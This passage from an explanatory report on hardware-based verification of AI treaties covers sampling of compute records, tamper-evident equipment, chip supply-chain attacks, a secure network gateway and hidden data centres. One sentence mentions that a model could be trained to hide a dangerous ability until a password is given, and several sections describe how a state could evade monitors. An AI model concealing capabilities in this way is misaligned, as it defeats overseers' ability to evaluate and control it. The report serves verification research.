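or about 95%. The result barely depends on the total number of segments, provided it is large. With a million segments, the neutral data centre would examine only 0.03% of them. This is why sampling could expose a banned training run that the Prover had split into a great many small jobs.

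Sampling works much worse for rare violations. If only 0.1% of segments break the rule, 300 checks have just a 26% chance of finding one, and the Verifier needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. A few conversations with a model might be enough to help someone design a biological weapon, so Harack and colleagues think rules against such uses may require checking a large share of all conversations.

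The calculation also assumes that a test detects every violation in the sample. If it misses half of them, the 95% falls to 78%. Some violations might escape every test. A developer could train a model to hide a dangerous ability until someone enters a password, or combine several permitted models into one forbidden system. More samples would not help if the test could not detect the trick. Sampling also cannot find work on undeclared chips, since that work leaves no record to sample.

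The scheme is also harder to apply to AI systems that use the internet or other outside tools. These systems can send and receive data as part of their normal work, which the authors warn may create problems nobody can resolve. This is a serious limitation because many AI systems now use such tools routinely.

### Harack's case for starting with existing tools

In April 2026, Harack argued that regulators and companies should not wait for the full scheme. Existing confidential computing is probably good enough for work of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. It could let outside auditors test a model's weights and training data without taking a copy. At present, developers usually only let auditors ask the model questions and read its answers.

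Harack points to a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data. This is good evidence that the basic exchange works between willing partners, but weak evidence that it would work under a treaty between rivals, where one side might spend years trying to break the system.

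Harack draws a similar line, saying it "might be foolhardy to bet against" the United States or China if either tried hard to break today's confidential computing. State secrets would need the stronger scheme, with commitments and a neutral data centre. Harack expects that scheme to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. The 2025 report estimated one to three years of intense effort for wide coverage. Both estimates count from the start of serious work, which Harack was still calling for nine months after the report appeared.

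## Whether rival states could trust the hardware

Every check in the Oxford scheme begins with equipment that records what the Prover's chips have done. That equipment is in the Prover's building, where the Prover could tamper with it. Both sides also have to worry that someone may have built a secret weakness into it at the factory. Even equipment that is free of tampering and hidden weaknesses cannot detect chips hidden outside the declared data center.

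### When the owner is the cheat

Cloud security usually assumes that the hardware's owner is fairly honest, because a cloud company caught taking its own chips apart would lose customers. That deterrent doesn't apply to a state hiding a military project. Researchers with physical access to the machines have already defeated commercial trusted execution environments.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies trying to avoid rules would mostly attack software, and signed firmware can stop much of that. Well-funded private groups might physically attack some chips. States could open a chip and rewire its circuits, but Ansari thinks that doing this to thousands of chips individually would cost too much even for them. Ansari worries more about a state that tampers with the chips' design or manufacture, because the flaw would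 reach every chip in a production run.

The cost argument is weaker for equipment that exists in small numbers. In the Oxford scheme, one network device might guard a pod of several hundred chips. A Prover that extracted that device's signing key might be able to forge records for the whole pod.

The proposed answer is to make tampering hard to hide. Engineers call hardware *tamper-resistant* if altering it is slow and costly, and *tamper-evident* if an alteration leaves traces. Ansari argues that a treaty needs tamper evidence more than it needs perfect tamper resistance, and compares this with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's inspectors make it more likely that other governments will find out if one misuses uranium, though they have no power to stop it.

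Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors check a whole data center at the start, then return for repairs, for random visits and whenever the Verifier demands an inspection. Between visits, cameras, acoustic detectors and motion sensors would watch for anyone opening the machines, without observing what the chips compute. Each device could also answer an encrypted query from the Verifier every few seconds, which would leave the Prover little time to take the device apart.

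Repairs complicate this plan, because AI chips often fail and a chip that stops responding is not proof of cheating. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use Meta's records from training Llama 3 to estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If even a tenth of those required someone to open a machine, an inspector would have to supervise nine or ten repairs a day at that one site. Harack and colleagues leave the cost of such supervision to future research.

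They also warn that no civilian AI data center is thought to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities, and that achieving that level of security will take years of intense work. Their estimate that wide coverage would take one to three years therefore looks optimistic, at least for agreements that cover state secrets.

### Why nobody can fully inspect a finished chip

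A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without disabling the chip. In principle, an inspector could photograph the top layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off and photograph the next one. This would destroy the chip, and the inspector could not prove that the remaining chips were identical to it.

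Destroying a random sample has the same weakness as the random checks on computing records: it would probably miss a rare alteration. If someone had altered only one chip in a data center of 10,000 and inspectors destroyed 300, their chance of finding it would be

$$\frac{300}{10{,}000} = 0.03$$

or 3%. One might be enough. For example, a single altered chip inside a pod could give an outsider access to large amounts of unencrypted data. Sampling therefore protects the Verifier against widespread alterations better than it protects the Prover against a single spy device.

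The alternative is for both sides to watch the chip being designed and made. Firms such as NVIDIA and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC owe their lead partly to trade secrets, and their governments would see the loss of those secrets as an economic and perhaps military threat. Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance unless somebody finds a way to check production without exposing the secrets.

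A more limited option is to review the design afterwards. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie and colleagues, considers a secure chip that went into production without international scrutiny. Its makers would share the design documents and source code with experts from the other side, who would question each decision and investigate any that looked suspicious. Engineers would correct flaws in the next generation. The review could build some confidence in the design, but it can't show that the factory followed the design.

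*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the whole process from design to manufacture. An attacker could hide a malicious component in a design that the chip maker bought from another firm, alter the silicon during fabrication, or swap a piece of silicon when the factory assembles the final package. A software update could not repair any of these once the chip was in use. According to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), hidden malicious circuits are mainly a risk during design and manufacture, whereas attacks that infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour are more common once it is in use.

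Ilhan and colleagues find that no existing technique gives enough protection by itself. They propose several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Neutral organisations would carry out the checks, and manufacturers would share data in ways that protected their secrets. Focusing on the most critical chips makes the task more manageable, since a treaty would need far fewer verification devices than AI chips. But the plan depends on manufacturers letting outsiders in, which commercial customers have not made them do.

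Awad is not an author of this paper, although Harack, the research lead of his lab, is.

### On the chip or outside it

Harack and colleagues have doubts about adding new on-chip features, but not about the confidential computing that some chips already offer. A new feature would probably require companies such as NVIDIA and Huawei to cooperate, and a rival government would have great difficulty confirming that it had no hidden purpose. Replacing enough of the world's existing chips would then take several more years.

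Off-chip equipment avoids much of this. A device that records network traffic doesn't have to calculate as fast as an AI chip, so it may not need the most advanced manufacturing. Rival states could build it together in an older type of factory, and inspectors can reliably image simple, single-layer chips with large features. Partly for these reasons, Harack and colleagues think development might take months rather than years, though that is the optimistic end of their range.

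On-chip features have three advantages. They are next to the calculations that a treaty would regulate, a few factories make nearly all the relevant chips, and the chips' complexity protects them because an attacker has to understand a circuit before altering it. Simple chips are easier for the Verifier to inspect but easier for the Prover to attack, and Harack and colleagues think relatively unsophisticated attackers might succeed. Off-chip devices would therefore depend heavily on cameras, seals and visits. They might also slow the data center if their simpler chips could not keep up with its traffic.

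The case for off-chip verification is stronger for an agreement in the next few years, because governments can add guards and cameras to a building much sooner than they can replace millions of chips.

### A gateway without a jointly trusted processor

The Oxford report did not settle what the parties should do if they could not agree on any single piece of network hardware, but it suggested installing two or more independently designed systems and comparing their commitments. Cankaya and colleagues develop a related idea in detail. Their *Secure Gateway Device* contains processors from both sides, and each side can check the other's work.

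The gateway would work as follows:

1. Every cable between the AI cluster and the outside world passes through the gateway. Inspectors have to make sure that there is no other way out.
2. The gateway rewrites the parts of each data packet's header that the Prover could use to hide a message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
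3. The Verifier's processor computes hashes of the packets' contents and sends them to the Verifier. The Prover keeps the contents.
4. An optical splitter, a passive component that divides a beam of light, gives the Prover a copy of everything sent to the Verifier. The Prover can confirm that it consists only of correct hashes.
5. The Verifier can later have some of the stored traffic checked against the hashes in a secure facility, as in the Oxford scheme.

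Step 2 requires random numbers, and whoever chose them could use them to send a secret message. The two sides therefore generate them together. The Prover's device picks a number $a$, the Verifier's device picks $b$, and each sends the other a commitment to its choice. They then reveal both numbers and combine them:

$$r = a \oplus b$$

If $a$ is 1011 and $b$ is 0110, then $r$ is 1101. The commitments prevent the side that reveals its number second from choosing it to produce the result it wants, so $r$ is random as long as one side chose honestly. Both sides can then use optical splitters to check that the gateway inserted the right numbers.

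With this design, rival states would have to trust the physics of a splitter, which runs no software, instead of a complicated processor. Cankaya and colleagues argue that the design could serve clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips using commercially available parts. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A single AI server, a gateway and a checking server would be enough for a first test.

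The designers have not built the hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,600 times as much. Other researchers have built equipment that rewrites packets at that speed, so the gap is probably an engineering problem. It is less certain whether the complete device would resist a skilled attacker, and the designers want specialists in cyber and physical security to try to break it.

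The largest known leak is through the AI model's own answers. Small variations in hardware can make more than one answer look legitimate, so the Prover can hide some information in the answers. In the paper's worst case, a very large cluster could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. The remedy is to make the calculations exactly repeatable, so that a checker can compute the one correct answer. Cankaya and colleagues report that this is already possible for *inference* under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that does it for a leading model with apparently little loss of speed.

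The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, but it does not directly detect the work. So a forbidden computation with a very short answer, such as a yes or a no, might still be useful. The gateway also doesn't remove the need for trust later on, because the secure facility that checks the data needs hardware both sides accept.

Awad is not an author of this paper either. Cankaya, its lead author, belongs to his lab.

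### Chips that nobody declared

Even a perfect gateway could not detect forbidden work that the Prover did in another building. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a hidden site has to be before other countries are likely to miss it. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, and its large cooling equipment looks out of place on a building that size. A site of 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and a site of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can find most sites of 10,000 if nobody is hiding them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. The threshold rests largely on one study of satellite images, in which a computer program found every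 data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better than that program did.

Deliberate concealment makes things worse. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Sites of that size could matter. If each chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, as in the earlier example of a cap at $10^{26}$ operations, 10,000 chips would reach the cap in

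$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^4 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 289 days. A site with 100,000 chips would need only 29 days.

Sales records give another rough limit. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Epoch had located far fewer chips, identifying the buildings that house only 15% of the total.

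New chips are much easier to track. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data center. In an emergency, governments could stop production at the few sites capable of it. If tracking worked from the first day of a treaty, the parties would only have to search for chips made earlier, and any hidden stock could not grow.

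The search could still fail for political reasons. Harack and colleagues point out that a government that finds a hidden site may be reluctant to reveal it if the evidence would expose its spies or surveillance methods. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards, which are far more numerous and harder to track.

### How close the hardware is to being ready

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are generally the least mature. Governments can already inspect buildings and restrict exports. Chips that count their own operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches all need more research. Ansari expects the critical mechanisms to take at least six to eight years from April 2026, including about four years for new chips to spread, so they would be ready in 2032 to 2034 at the earliest.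 Ansari also fears that advanced chip-making may spread to more countries between about 2032 and 2036, which would make it harder for governments to impose new features on manufacturers.

This looks much more pessimistic than the Oxford report's estimate of one to three years, but the estimates cover different equipment. Ansari gives most weight to new on-chip features and does not list network devices that commit to traffic. The Oxford scheme relies on those devices and on features that chips already have. Ansari's ratings are also one author's reading of the published literature, and parts of it are out of date. For example, Ansari writes that GPUs cannot yet use confidential computing for jobs that span several chips, but NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can do this in groups of up to eight.

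In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered a wider range of methods and interviewed 18 experts. They propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology: security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three use people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work.

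Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers based on people could be ready soonest because they need little new technology, but a government might evade them by staffing a secret project with a small, loyal team. Harack and colleagues accept people-based methods as a supplement but would not make a high-stakes agreement depend on them.

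Aidan O'Gara and colleagues reached a similar view of today's chips in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). Harack and colleagues cite that paper for the point that trusted execution environments have limited ability to withstand sophisticated attacks.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the field is small. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford report and the paper by Baker and colleagues. Onni Aarne, another author of the Oxford report, helped produce the development times that Ansari uses. Still, nobody in this group claims that hardware on sale today could verify a treaty between hostile states without inspections and further research.

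The Oxford report's doubts are about new features inside leading AI chips, so the plan by Awad's lab to design governance hardware doesn't conflict with them. Harack and colleagues list devices that commit to network traffic among their research priorities, and Cankaya's gateway is one such device.

Awad's own research fits less naturally because designs such as Plutus change the GPU itself. A Verifier could rely on them only after a manufacturer had adopted them and the new chips had replaced many older ones. Manufacturers might adopt such designs anyway to reassure cloud customers, and a treaty could then rely on the protection without requiring it. Awad's expertise could be useful sooner in the gateways and the neutral data center, whose processors also need to protect their memory from people with physical access.
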